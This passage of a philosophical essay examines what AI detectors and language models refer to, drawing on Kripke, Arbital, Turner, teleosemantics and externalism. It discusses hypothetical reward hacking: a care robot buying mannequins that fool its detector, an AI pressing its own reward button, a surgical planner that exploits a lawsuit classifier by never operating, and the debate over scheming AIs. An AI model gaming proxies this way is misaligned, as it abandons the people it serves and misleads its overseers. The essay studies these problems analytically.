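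Devitt's solution was that the person who gives a name must have some idea of what sort of thing they are naming. According to Douglas, the philosopher Martin Kusch objected that the same question arises about this idea. Suppose someone names Saul Kripke while thinking "I am naming an individual". A sceptic could suggest that by "individual" they meant "quindividual", a thing that can consist of Kripke until 2006 and Hilary Putnam afterwards.

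Douglas answers that a community of speakers accepts some uses of a word and rejects others, and that these habits depend on the word's causal history. Nobody would accept "quindividual" as a reading of "individual". This seems a reasonable defence of people who talk to each other. It is a weaker defence of the detector, because the designers have the thought "living human being" but training gives the detector only their labels.

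### What past use leaves open

Kusch's odd word follows the pattern of a famous example in Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* explains it, you have never dealt with numbers larger than 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A "bizarre skeptic" then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

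x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and you now answer 125 to "68 + 57". Quus is a function that matches plus when both numbers are smaller than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All your earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit plus, and if you meant quus, you should have answered 5. Saul Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

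Your past answers cannot be that fact. Your dispositions to give further answers look more promising, but they are finite, and "plus" has a correct answer for infinitely many pairs of numbers. Kripke also considers and rejects the reply that plus is the simpler hypothesis. The sceptic concludes that there is no such fact and that nobody means anything by any word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and he did not endorse it.

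If nobody in the care robot's training pictures is over 105, the labels fit "human" and "human aged 105 or under" equally well. Yudkowsky would ask which category the detector will apply, and engineers can find out by showing it somebody aged 106. Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes the detector's answer right or wrong, and the answer itself can't settle that because it might be a mistake. A good inductive bias could therefore solve Yudkowsky's problem without solving the sceptic's.

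*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the sceptic's argument to language models. It argues that patterns in the training data can explain why a model uses a word correctly in familiar contexts, but cannot justify assuming that the word keeps its meaning in unfamiliar ones. This is a fair warning about tests, but the sceptic's argument also applies to people. Kripke's example was a person doing arithmetic, so if the sceptic is right, the designers' own word "human" has no definite meaning either.

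### The finger and the strawberry

A learner with a sensible bias will ignore the concept "human aged 105 or under", but it may still learn the wrong link in the chain of causes that produces its labels. In Arbital's strawberry example, that chain runs from the farm to a strawberry on a pedestal, then through the second user's judgement to the button. The links nearer the button predict the labels better.

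Suppose the users go through 10,000 scenes. In 40 of them, a plastic strawberry has got in among the real ones and fools the second user. In another 10, the second user presses the button by accident. (Arbital's example is a user who slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry.) Three candidate categories would then do as follows:

| Category | Wrong about plastic strawberries | Wrong about accidents | Agreement with the labels |
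|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | 40 | 10 | 99.5% |
| Things the second user takes for strawberries | 0 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Whatever leads to a button press | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In general, an early event in the chain can affect the label only through later links, so a category about a later link automatically accounts for it, but a category about strawberries cannot account for what happens after the strawberry reaches the pedestal. Labelling errors therefore shift the learned category from the strawberry towards the labeller. To predict every label, an AI would have to consider even whether there was a banana peel on the control room floor.

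Engineers can check the labels and remove accidental errors. But the remaining errors will be those that also fool the checkers, such as very good plastic strawberries labelled as real ones, and these examples fit the concept "things people take for strawberries" better than "strawberries".

Strawberries are simpler than human psychology, but a preference for simple categories favours them less as more labels of the same kind are collected. Imagine a learner that looks for the shortest description of all the labels, made up of a category and a list of exceptions to it. With 10,000 scenes, switching from "strawberries" to "things the second user takes for strawberries" shortens the list from 50 exceptions to 10. That saves about 340 bits, or roughly 40 characters of text, which is too little to describe what fools people. With a million scenes and the same error rates, the saving is about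 34,000 bits, or some 700 words. And an AI that already had a good model of people for other purposes could refer to that model in very few extra bits.

An ordinary image detector is fairly safe from the extreme version of this problem, because it sees only the picture and cannot represent the second user's hand or the control room floor. The danger Arbital describes is an AI that understands only strawberries during development and comes to understand the second user later. Such an AI might test its hypotheses by experiment, which would make things worse. If it pressed the button while the pedestal was empty, the scene would get a positive label, and that result would support the hypothesis "whatever leads to a button press". Yudkowsky had the same complaint about Hibbard's 2004 amendment, in which people's agreement reinforces the machine's definition of happiness. He thought the machine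 would mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

Arbital lists several possible remedies. The AI could be conservative and fetch the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket as in training. It could ask whether the users meant strawberries or things that look like strawberries, as long as it asked in words and did not experiment on them. Or engineers could forbid it to use its model of the second user when it learns the category, but the AI might then learn some very complicated property of the object on the pedestal that amounts to "would fool the second user". Arbital nevertheless describes the problem as one that machine learning might solve. Its *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* proposes testing a solution by building a system that can fake its own sensory input and showing that it still goes after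 the real object.

### From 0.02 per cent to nearly everything

Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* sets aside philosophical doubts about what a strawberry is, because people know well enough unless someone is trying to fool them. A planner can cause the same confusion as a deceiver without intending to, just by looking for the easiest way to reach its goal.

Suppose that 200 of the care robot's million test images, or 0.02 per cent, show mannequins that its detector classifies as humans. The company now gives the robot $10 million to keep as many humans as possible safe for a year, and the robot uses its detector to count them. A year of care for one person costs $50,000, so the money would cover care for 200 people. A mannequin costs $100 and needs no care, so the same money would buy 100,000 mannequins, which the robot would count as 500 times as many humans kept safe.

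The robot does not have to spend everything on mannequins for them to dominate the result. If it spends a fraction s of its budget on them and the rest on people, the proportion of its "humans" that are mannequins is

500s / (500s + 1 − s).

With 1 per cent of the budget this comes to 83 per cent, and with 10 per cent it comes to 98 per cent.

The robot's best plan depends on the price of the cheapest thing that fools the detector, and the figure of 200 images doesn't affect this calculation. The test measured how often mannequins appeared in a collection of photographs, which has little to do with how many a planner can buy. If only 2 images in a million had shown mannequins, the robot would still do best by buying them. If engineers improved the detector until only a $5,000 model with warm skin and a moving chest could fool it, the robot could still "protect" ten times as many models as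 people. The price would have to exceed $50,000 before the robot would do better by protecting people.

This example assumes a robot that can place large orders and whose only aim is to maximise a count. A robot that answers alarms in one building has much less scope for this kind of failure, and an accountant would presumably notice large orders. But the example still shows why an error rate that is acceptable in a detector may not be acceptable in a goal.

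Yudkowsky thought that Hibbard's proposal would fail even with a perfect category. Suppose a machine's category "smile" matched Hibbard's own judgement for every human facial expression. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The mistake in that case is the choice of goal, since the category is exactly what Hibbard asked for.

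### Turner's reply

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, thinks that arguments like this badly underestimate real neural networks. His dispute with *Magical Categories* began with a passage in which Yudkowsky mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a network on winning and losing games. Sixteen years later, a reader commented that people had more or less done this, since language models had learned chess from records of games and Stockfish, a leading chess program, now used a neural network trained on board positions. The reader thought this left Yudkowsky's main point intact. Turner thought it refuted the point, because the "simple little words" Yudkowsky had made fun of turned out to work. Turner also reported the language model's correct answer about the molecular smiley.

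A critic objected that any model trained to please human raters would do the same. One of Turner's defenders replied that a model can't please raters in general without learning what people count as a smile, so it must have learned the category that Yudkowsky said was so hard to convey. The critic agreed that it had, but said that Yudkowsky never expected a powerful AI to lack such knowledge. Another participant objected that the critic was assuming that the model seeks high ratings. Turner disputes that assumption because he thinks the reward in training only controls how strongly each example changes the network.

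Turner's test shows that a model can learn the intended answer to Yudkowsky's example from training on human text. The test is not strong evidence about new cases, because people had been discussing molecular smileys online since 2006 and the model may have read the answer. Better evidence for Turner's view is that language models follow instructions unlike any in their training, and can do so in other languages even when they learned to follow instructions from English examples.

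Turner has also criticised counting arguments in general. His main target is an argument in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) about AIs that behave well in training to gain power later. According to this argument, many different goals could lead an AI to scheme in this way, while an AI that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

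Turner's answer uses a parody from Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The parody concerns a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions from problems to answers. The researchers trained the network on 992 problems, which leaves about 10^430,096,561 functions that get all 992 right. Almost all of these give nonsense on the remaining problems. If counting functions were a good guide to what a network learns, this one should have learned nonsense, but it learned to add.

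Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that a network can represent the nonsense functions. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks to do badly on new images. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training images but scored less than 53 per cent on the test images, where guessing would score 50. A network trained in the ordinary way was also perfect on the training images, and it scored 98.5 per cent on the test images. The internal numbers of the poisoned networks often differed little from those of the ordinary one. So networks that fit the labels but fail on new images do exist, and ordinary training avoids them.

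One commenter objected that engineers had worked for years to find methods that avoid overfitting, so their success now does not show that the original worry was unreasonable. That seems right as history, but Turner still has a good point that we can't use the number of functions that fit a network's data to infer what the network will learn.

*counting arguments in ai safety* explains the underlying mistake with a puzzle. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and the puzzle is how likely a random chord, a straight line between two points on the edge, is to be longer than a side of the triangle. If you choose the chord's two ends at random, the answer is 1/3. If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If you choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer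 is 1/4. The puzzle has no answer until somebody specifies how the chord is chosen. Similarly, we learn little from "most goals are unfriendly" until somebody specifies how training chooses goals.

A commenter replied that friendly goals will be rare under almost any reasonable way of choosing goals, unless somebody deliberately builds in a preference for them. The post's author answered with an analogy from biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. The author conceded that counting provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems.

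According to Turner, Evan Hubinger, who also works on alignment, agreed that arguments based on counting functions are invalid. Hubinger said that his own arguments had always been about parameter settings or a formal measure of simplicity. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and many different settings can produce the same function. If training picked at random among the settings that fit the data, a function with a million settings would be a million times as likely as a function with one. Turner accepts that counting settings is much better than counting functions, but replies that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to do it for the cases that matter. He reports that Hubinger agrees with him on this point.

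Researchers have some idea of what this bias favours. In a 2019 paper that Carlsmith cites, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argue that deep learning generalises because the map from parameters to functions "is biased towards simple functions". More recently, *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires understanding how training data shape a network's structure and generalisation.

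A bias towards simplicity makes a network less likely to learn "human aged 105 or under", which is "human" with a needless complication. It does not clearly make L less likely, because for a system that sees only pictures, "looks human" may well be simpler than "is a living human being". The 98.5 per cent in Goldstein's experiment does not rule out L, since H, L and T would all do well on a test of that kind. Turner and his allies have shown that networks usually avoid absurd categories, but not that they avoid sensible categories the designers did not intend.

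An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues suggests that both sides are partly right. They trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right, and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. It had learned a simple proxy, something that matches the intended target in training but can differ from it elsewhere. Yet placing the coin at random in about 2 per cent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those levels. For the care robot, this suggests that a modest number of well-chosen pictures of mannequins would help more than another million ordinary pictures.

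Better pictures may not be enough once a planner searches for whatever scores best. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a classifier picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system compared more plans, they expect it would find ones that exploit the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never perform the surgery. They argue that the extra search would not turn it into a schemer that blackmails the management.

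## The case that training fixes what a detector refers to

Many categories fit the care robot's labels, but the detector also has a training history. Training repeatedly adjusted its weights to improve its score, and the state that switches on for humans survived because it helped. Teleosemantics is the view that a state represents whatever evolution or training selected it to track. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the general idea as the claim that the contents of mental representations depend at least partly on functions. History is central to teleosemantics, though Fodor deliberately left it out of his own conditions for meaning.

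A function, in this sense, is whatever an item's predecessors did that explains why the item exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is a function, because only it kept earlier animals alive. A heart in cardiac arrest still has that function but fails to perform it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this to cells in the visual cortex that evolution selected for detecting edges. The cells also respond to Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which people see edges where the paper is blank. Their function is still to detect edges, so their response misrepresents the blank paper as having an edge.

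If training selected the detector's state for tracking humans, later misfires do not change what the state means. The mannequins that set it off at dusk, which were a problem for informational theories, would then be ordinary mistakes. The state does not have to be right most of the time. A rabbit that bolts at every shadow may be wrong nineteen times in twenty, but its alarm state can still represent predators, because the one correct alarm explains why such rabbits left descendants. Likewise, the detector's state can still represent humans in the night corridor, where half its alarms are false.

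### The frog and the fly

All this depends on what training selected the state for, which can be hard to settle, as philosophers' favourite example shows. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. In a pond these are mostly flies, which it eats, but it also snaps at a passing speck of dirt. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, takes the usual view that the frog has misrepresented the dirt as a fly. But other insects would feed the frog just as well, and "fly" is only one description of what its ancestors caught.

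Ruth Millikan answers by looking at the mechanisms that use the signal, which she calls its consumers. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains her distinction between producers and consumers with monkey alarm calls. The monkey that calls is the producer, the monkeys that respond are the consumers, and the call means whatever circumstance would make their response appropriate. In the frog, the signal's consumers are the tongue and stomach. Snapping helps the frog only if what it snaps at is nourishing, so on Millikan's account the signal represents food.

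Karen Neander focused instead on the producer of the representation, the frog's visual system, and asked what evolution selected it to respond to. Eyes cannot respond to nourishment as such. She drew on laboratory work with toads, which will hunt a strip of cardboard if it moves lengthwise like a worm. On her view, the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. So a healthy frog that snaps at a moving speck of dirt has represented it correctly, even though it gets no food.

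Fodor complained that natural selection cannot decide between these descriptions. A frog that catches more flies leaves more offspring, and it makes no difference whether we describe the catch as flies, as food or as small dark moving things. Marc Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to answer him and reports a consensus that none is convincing. The philosopher Frances Egan, in a comment under *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, said much the same of informational and teleological theories alike: none picks out content as fine-grained as we take our own to be. (She also said that she did not remember anyone describing this as the accepted view at Rutgers.)

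Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries are misguided, because a theory of representation is a scientific theory and should be judged by what it explains. That seems fair for frogs, since a biologist can explain a frog's behaviour without choosing between "food" and "fly". It is less reassuring for a planner, which may create situations where the two descriptions apply to different things.

The robot's candidates partly match the frog's. L, the things that look human, corresponds to "small dark moving thing", since both describe what the sensor can pick up. H, living humans, corresponds to "food", since both describe what makes the resulting action worthwhile. T, the things labellers would tag as human, has no counterpart, because the frog has no labeller. The detector gets a better score for firing at a waxwork if the waxwork also fooled the labeller, but a frog that swallows a pellet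 goes hungry regardless of how anyone would label the pellet.

### Dretske's learning period

Dretske proposed that meaning becomes fixed during a limited period of learning. A child learning the word "dog" sees dogs in good light, and her parents correct her until some state in her head responds to dogs and to nothing else she meets. Once this learning period ends, the state means *dog*, so if a fox later triggers it, she has made a mistake.

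Fodor had two objections. The first is that it is hard to say when the lessons end, since children go on learning words for years. The second, more serious, is that if a fox had passed at dusk during the lessons, the child would have called it a dog then too, and it was luck that none did. The state was therefore sensitive to foxes at dusk as well as dogs, even during the learning period.

The objection about timing does not apply to the care robot, at least if engineers freeze its weights on a known date, but the objection about foxes applies in full. Even if the training set contained no mannequins at dusk, the detector would have fired at one had it been included, so its state was never sensitive to humans alone.

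A defender of Dretske could reply that the child's parents would have said "No, that's a fox". Similarly, a picture of a mannequin would have come with a label, and training would have corrected the detector. This reply has some force, because it distinguishes the errors that training would have removed from the responses it would have kept. But if possible corrections fix the meaning, they fix it as T rather than H. A labeller who could see the mannequin's stand would have tagged it "not human", and the detector would have learned to ignore it. A good waxwork would have fooled the labeller, so training would have strengthened the detector's response to it. The reply also relies on corrections that never happened, and they would have produced a different detector.

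### Training on text

The problem is harder for language models, whose training need not include any pictures of humans. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that pure language models such as GPT-3 cannot represent the world outside language. On his view, what the parts of a system represent depends on what the whole system is supposed to do. A medical program that diagnoses rashes needs information about skin, whereas GPT-3 was supposed to continue texts, which requires information about which words tend to follow which.

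GPT-3 could also answer trivia questions, such as who was king of England immediately before John. Butlin thought that its grasp of which sentences are likely was enough to explain this. People can use such a model to find things out, but he did not count this use among the functions that fix content, because it played no part in shaping the model. He was more hopeful about chatbots with practical jobs. Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified his position.

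Grindrod agrees with the 2021 argument and adds a thought experiment in which a model is trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words stand for nothing. The model would presumably get just as good at predicting the next word, so predicting well does not require a connection to the world.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* is the most developed reply to this kind of argument. Its title adapts a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one string of symbols and find more strings, but never gets from the symbols to the things. A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of symbols. Something still has to connect them to the world, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people have called "grounding":

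- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to the thing it is about.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a word to stored sights, sounds and movements.
- **Relational grounding** connects words to other words, as "bachelor" is connected to "unmarried".
- **Communicative grounding** is the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects words to a store of facts, such as a medical database.

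They argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world, rather than just to other representations. A stored image of a dog or an entry in a database is another representation. Shared understanding between speakers presupposes that their thoughts are already about something. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

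Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Information alone does not allow for error, as Dretske's definition showed, but a state with a function can fail to perform it. For the state to be about the world, the standard for success must involve the world, and the standard of predicting the next word correctly involves only words.

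A language model can meet the condition about information fairly easily. People who live in the world wrote the text it is trained on, and most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on what others have told them. The dispute is over the condition about selection, and Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two arguments that models can meet it.

Their more cautious argument concerns ordinary training on text. People can describe the same situation in many ways. Suppose there are 1,000 situations and 10,000 styles of describing each. A model that memorised every combination would need 10 million entries, while one that represented situations and styles separately would need 11,000. Training therefore favours states that track the situations behind the text. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on transcripts of Othello games, seems to have developed such states. Its activations record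 whether each square on the board is empty, "mine" or "yours". When researchers flipped the recorded state of a square, the model's predictions about legal moves changed to match.

This is a good answer to Grindrod's artificial language, which has no underlying situations for a model to discover. But Othello transcripts obey strict rules, and the paper claims only that the argument works in limited domains. In other domains, the hidden cause of a text is often what its writer believed. A model that predicts Bob's letters about his safe needs to track his belief that the safe holds a diamond, whether or not it does.

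A more ambitious argument is based on preference training. After a model's initial training, developers show it pairs of answers, marked with which one human judges preferred, and adjust its weights to make the preferred answers more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if the judges choose the more truthful answers, training selects internal states because they carry information about how things are. The model may still make many mistakes, because its function, not its success rate, sets the standard of correctness.

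Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether meaning is present, when models write impressively without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, because quite simple animals have states with content. Their reply seems right, but a different weakness remains, because the adjustment depends on which answer the judge preferred. The judges' opinions explain all of their choices, while truth explains only most of them. When a falsehood fools the judges, training selects for the falsehood, just as the care robot's training selects for waxworks.

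### Millikan's theory applied to words

Grindrod asks whether a model's words are meaningful, and thinks the debate has been wrong to concentrate on whether its inner states are. He applies Millikan's theory of language, on which a word is a device that people keep copying because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. A declarative sentence, for instance, has the function of producing beliefs, and does so by corresponding to some state of affairs. An utterance gets its meaning from this history of copying, and nothing needs to be going on in the speaker's mind at the time.

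Unlike an ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand, a language model has copied how people use words. Grindrod argues that it has also analysed the factors that made people use each word where they did, so the word's function helps to explain why the model produces it. He says this isn't true of a crude program that picks each word based only on the previous one. The difference between the program and the model seems to be one of degree, and Grindrod concedes that the explanation works differently for models than for people.

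His argument also applies to the robot's training labels, because the tag "human" is an English word and a labeller who puts it on a waxwork has used it wrongly. If the detector's output counts as another copy of that word, it means H, even though training rewarded the detector for reproducing the labeller's mistakes. But an image detector has not analysed how people use the word "human", and it has only two outputs, one of which the engineers chose to call "human".

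### What the robot's training selected

A typical detector produces a number p between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the tag is "human". Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for each picture is

−ln p, if the tag is "human"

−ln(1 − p), if the tag is "not human".

Nothing in this formula stands for a living human. Suppose a labeller has tagged a photograph of a waxwork as human. If the detector gives it a p of 0.1, which is a good answer by the standard of H, the loss is about 2.30, but if p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Training will therefore push the detector towards 0.9, which is the worse answer by that standard.

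Humans still come into the explanation, because the tags would not exist without them. The company told the labellers to mark humans, and they nearly always did. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, such as predicting the next word, from an ultimate function that it serves by doing so. We could say that the detector matches tags to track humans. But Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, has any function beyond the matching, and a detector that matches pictures with one of two tags seems very similar to CLIP. The best reason for treating the detector differently is that the company told its labellers what to mark, whereas people wrote CLIP's captions for all sorts of purposes.

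What the detector refers to depends on the version of the theory. On Neander's version it refers to L, because a detector that receives only pixels can respond only to how things look. On Dretske's version it refers to T if we count the corrections that training would have made, and to something closer to L if we do not.

In Millikan's version, what the detector's state is about depends on what uses that state. During training, only the loss calculation uses it, and the loss is low when the output matches the tag, so the state is about T. In the finished robot, the parts that open doors and lift people use it. These parts need living humans to do any good, but that affects what the state is about only if the results of their actions shaped them. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about SayCan, a robot in which a language model plans the steps and a separate system carries them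 out. The outcome never changes the language model, so having a body adds nothing to what the model's states are about.

If the company instead trained the whole robot in simulated fires and kept the versions that brought the most residents out alive, it would discard versions that rescued mannequins, however convincing the mannequins were. Millikan's theory would then support H. In a recent post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training does connect perception and action with success. The measure of success needs as much care as the labels did, because if the company counted survivors by their wristband signals, a robot could score just as well by rescuing the wristbands without the residents.

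The designers' purpose also points to H. A new corkscrew is for opening bottles even if it has never opened one, because someone made it for that purpose. The designers wanted to keep humans safe, and this aim guided which pictures they chose and what they told labellers. But if their purpose is enough to fix the meaning, a hopeless detector that fires at lamp posts also means *human*. The meaning would then come from the people who interpret the machine, which Harnad wanted to avoid.

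For a detector shaped only by labels, T has the strongest claim, since it describes what training rewarded. Even if H were correct, that would help the designers less than they might hope, because the robot would still buy its 100,000 mannequins, although doing so would count as a mistake.

### When later training rewards something else

Suppose staff complain that the robot raises too many alarms at night. The company gives them a button marked "nuisance" and retrains the detector on 2,000 presses. The state now tends to switch on for people the staff would want to know about. Is it now about those people, or is it still about humans but somewhat unreliable?

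If the whole history counts equally, a million labels should outweigh 2,000 presses. Some philosophers of biology, including Peter Godfrey-Smith, hold instead that an item's function is whatever explains why it has persisted recently, which would favour the staff. Coelho Mollo and Millière lean towards the view that functions can change quickly. They imagine a network that starts out, by chance, with the exact weights of a fully trained model. In their view, its states would represent nothing because they have no history, but even brief training would begin to give them functions. They also defend preference training by arguing that a small adjustment can introduce a new standard of correctness. If a little training can create content, it can presumably also replace existing content.

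Retraining may change what the detector refers to without changing its weights. The detector might already suit the staff so well that retraining leaves it exactly as it was. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe states that persist through further training because the information they carry matters for success. By that standard, the detector's state could acquire a new function simply by surviving retraining. An inspector who compared the weights before and after would find no difference, and would need the training records to learn that the content had changed.

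Such a change leaves the robot's behaviour exactly as it was, so an engineer may reasonably doubt that it matters. It matters more if training continues, because as long as the button supplies the reward, further rounds will correct the detector to match what the staff want rather than to detect living humans. If the staff would rather not hear about a resident who calls out every night, the detector will learn to ignore her.

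Real systems go through many such rounds, with different rewards for accuracy, speed, cost and user satisfaction. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the resulting contents are "alien" and match no human concept. The robot's state might then be about a category that served all those rewards but has no name in English and is distinct from H, L and T.

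## The case that a language community fixes what an AI's words refer to

People can mean the right thing by a word even when they are partly mistaken about that thing. In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis for years. The man knows that it hurts, stiffens his fingers and is common in old age. He tells his doctor he is afraid that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

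Burge concluded that the man had a false belief about arthritis. If he had meant a wider ailment that can affect thighs, the doctor would have given him no reason to change his mind. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and the same inner life, in a community whose doctors also use "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh. There his word would stand for the wider ailment, and his fear might be correct. The difference in meaning comes from how other speakers use the word, whereas on Twin Earth it comes from the liquid in the rivers.

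If this carries over to AI, a system could have a somewhat wrong idea of humans and still refer to them. A robot that mistakes realistic mannequins for humans could still mean *human* by "human", just as the patient meant arthritis by "arthritis", provided it uses the word as a member of the community does. An image detector does not use words that way. Language models are better candidates because they learn from text written by people who do.

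### Luke, the ants and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen develop this idea with the example of Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, in which Peano is credited with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, although Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. If ants at a picnic happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the trail would not be false, because it would not be about anyone.

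Luke cannot even rely on the description "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano", because we can suppose that their contemporaries called both men Georg Kreisel and that later generations gave them the names we know.

Suppose that developers train a language model on the text Luke read, and it produces the same sentence. Many people would say that the model's words, like the ants' marks, don't refer to anything, because the model receives only strings of symbols and nobody can work out what a symbol stands for from its shape. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings have histories. People wrote "Peano" to refer to Peano, having learned the name from others who did the same. This history determines whom Luke is talking about, even though he knows nothing of it.

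They say they have undermined one tempting argument against reference but have no decisive argument for it. Their claim is about the model's words, and they leave aside whether the model itself refers to things as a speaker does. The claim also depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community in the relevant sense. They think models look closer to Luke than to the ants, since models take part in conversations in fairly ordinary ways, but they treat this as preliminary evidence that other considerations could outweigh.

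Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!", most of us would accept that he had joined our speech community and that his words referred to things outside the chamber. The example makes it hard to insist that reference requires eyes and hands. But Izzy is a human being who presumably wants to get out, so his case doesn't show that words used by a system with no wants or intentions would also refer.

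### How a model might inherit a name

Kripke's chain depends on each speaker intending to keep the name's reference fixed. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention. They add that the intention would have to be an undemanding one, of the kind we attribute to a child who uses names successfully but could not explain what reference is.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch tries to show that the names a language model uses can refer even if the model has no mental states, which he assumes for the sake of argument. He separates fixing a name's reference from passing that reference on. A model without senses cannot point at a baby and name him, but nearly all the names it uses already have bearers, so it only has to join an existing chain of use.

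In Koch's view, a speaker who already knows a name joins the community's use of it as long as she does not intend to depart from that use. Someone who mentions Barack Obama several times a day does not form a fresh intention each time to follow earlier speakers. Koch grants that first learning the name takes something more, because something must keep her later use in line with earlier use. In people this is an intention, but he argues that in a language model it is the design, since developers build the model to use words as its training texts use them. A system built to continue existing usage will not give the name "Napoleon" to an aardvark. Koch notes that this depends on how developers train current models, and that they could train one to depart from human usage.

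He extends the argument from names to what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms, which apply to whatever is of the same kind as certain samples. They include "money" and "woman" as well as "water" and "tiger". "Human" seems to be one too, since people learn it from examples and accept that something that looked like an example could turn out to be a waxwork. If Koch is right, "human" in a model's output refers to the same things as it does when we use it.

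The argument moves from using a word in the same way to using it for the same thing, and that step is doubtful. Training a model to predict the next word makes its pattern of words resemble ours, but Kripke's condition was about keeping the referent the same. When a word has one established use, matching the pattern is probably a good enough substitute for keeping the referent. This is less clear when one string of letters has several uses, which is where the main objection to Koch and his allies begins.

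Butlin, who thinks that what a system represents depends on its job, draws a different line. Mandelkern and Linzen say he holds that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models. A chatbot that sorts patients for a clinic must also accept correction. If it calls a felt-pen mark a tattoo and the patient objects, a well-built chatbot will change how it uses the word, much as Burge's patient did. Developers now train most language models further to answer questions and carry out tasks, so Butlin's distinction may separate two stages in the development of the same system.

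### Do the words need intentions behind them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that nothing can replace the speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They will naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, which would make her statement true. Yet most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to settle which kind of bat her sentence is about.

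Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model that produces the same sentence has no such intention, so nothing settles the matter and the output is strictly meaningless. It seems meaningful because readers treat it as if a competent speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz" meaning, and they accept that people can gain real knowledge by relying on it.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not require much intention from a speaker. Sita need not think about the conventions of English. She only needs to have two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and to be led by the animal concept to say "bat". Whether models have intentions is therefore partly an empirical question, and here Mandelkern and Linzen's case is weaker. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true of the vector a model starts from, but its later layers adjust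 the vector to fit the surrounding words. They cite work by Andy Coenen and colleagues on BERT, an early language model, in which the adjusted vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. If a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi", one can often tell from such vectors whether the sentence concerns the fruit or the bird.

A cluster that leads a model to write about orchards instead of feathers begins to look like the concept that led Sita to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the cluster reflects only which words occur together. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. If that community's texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as a model trained on ours and give the same answers.

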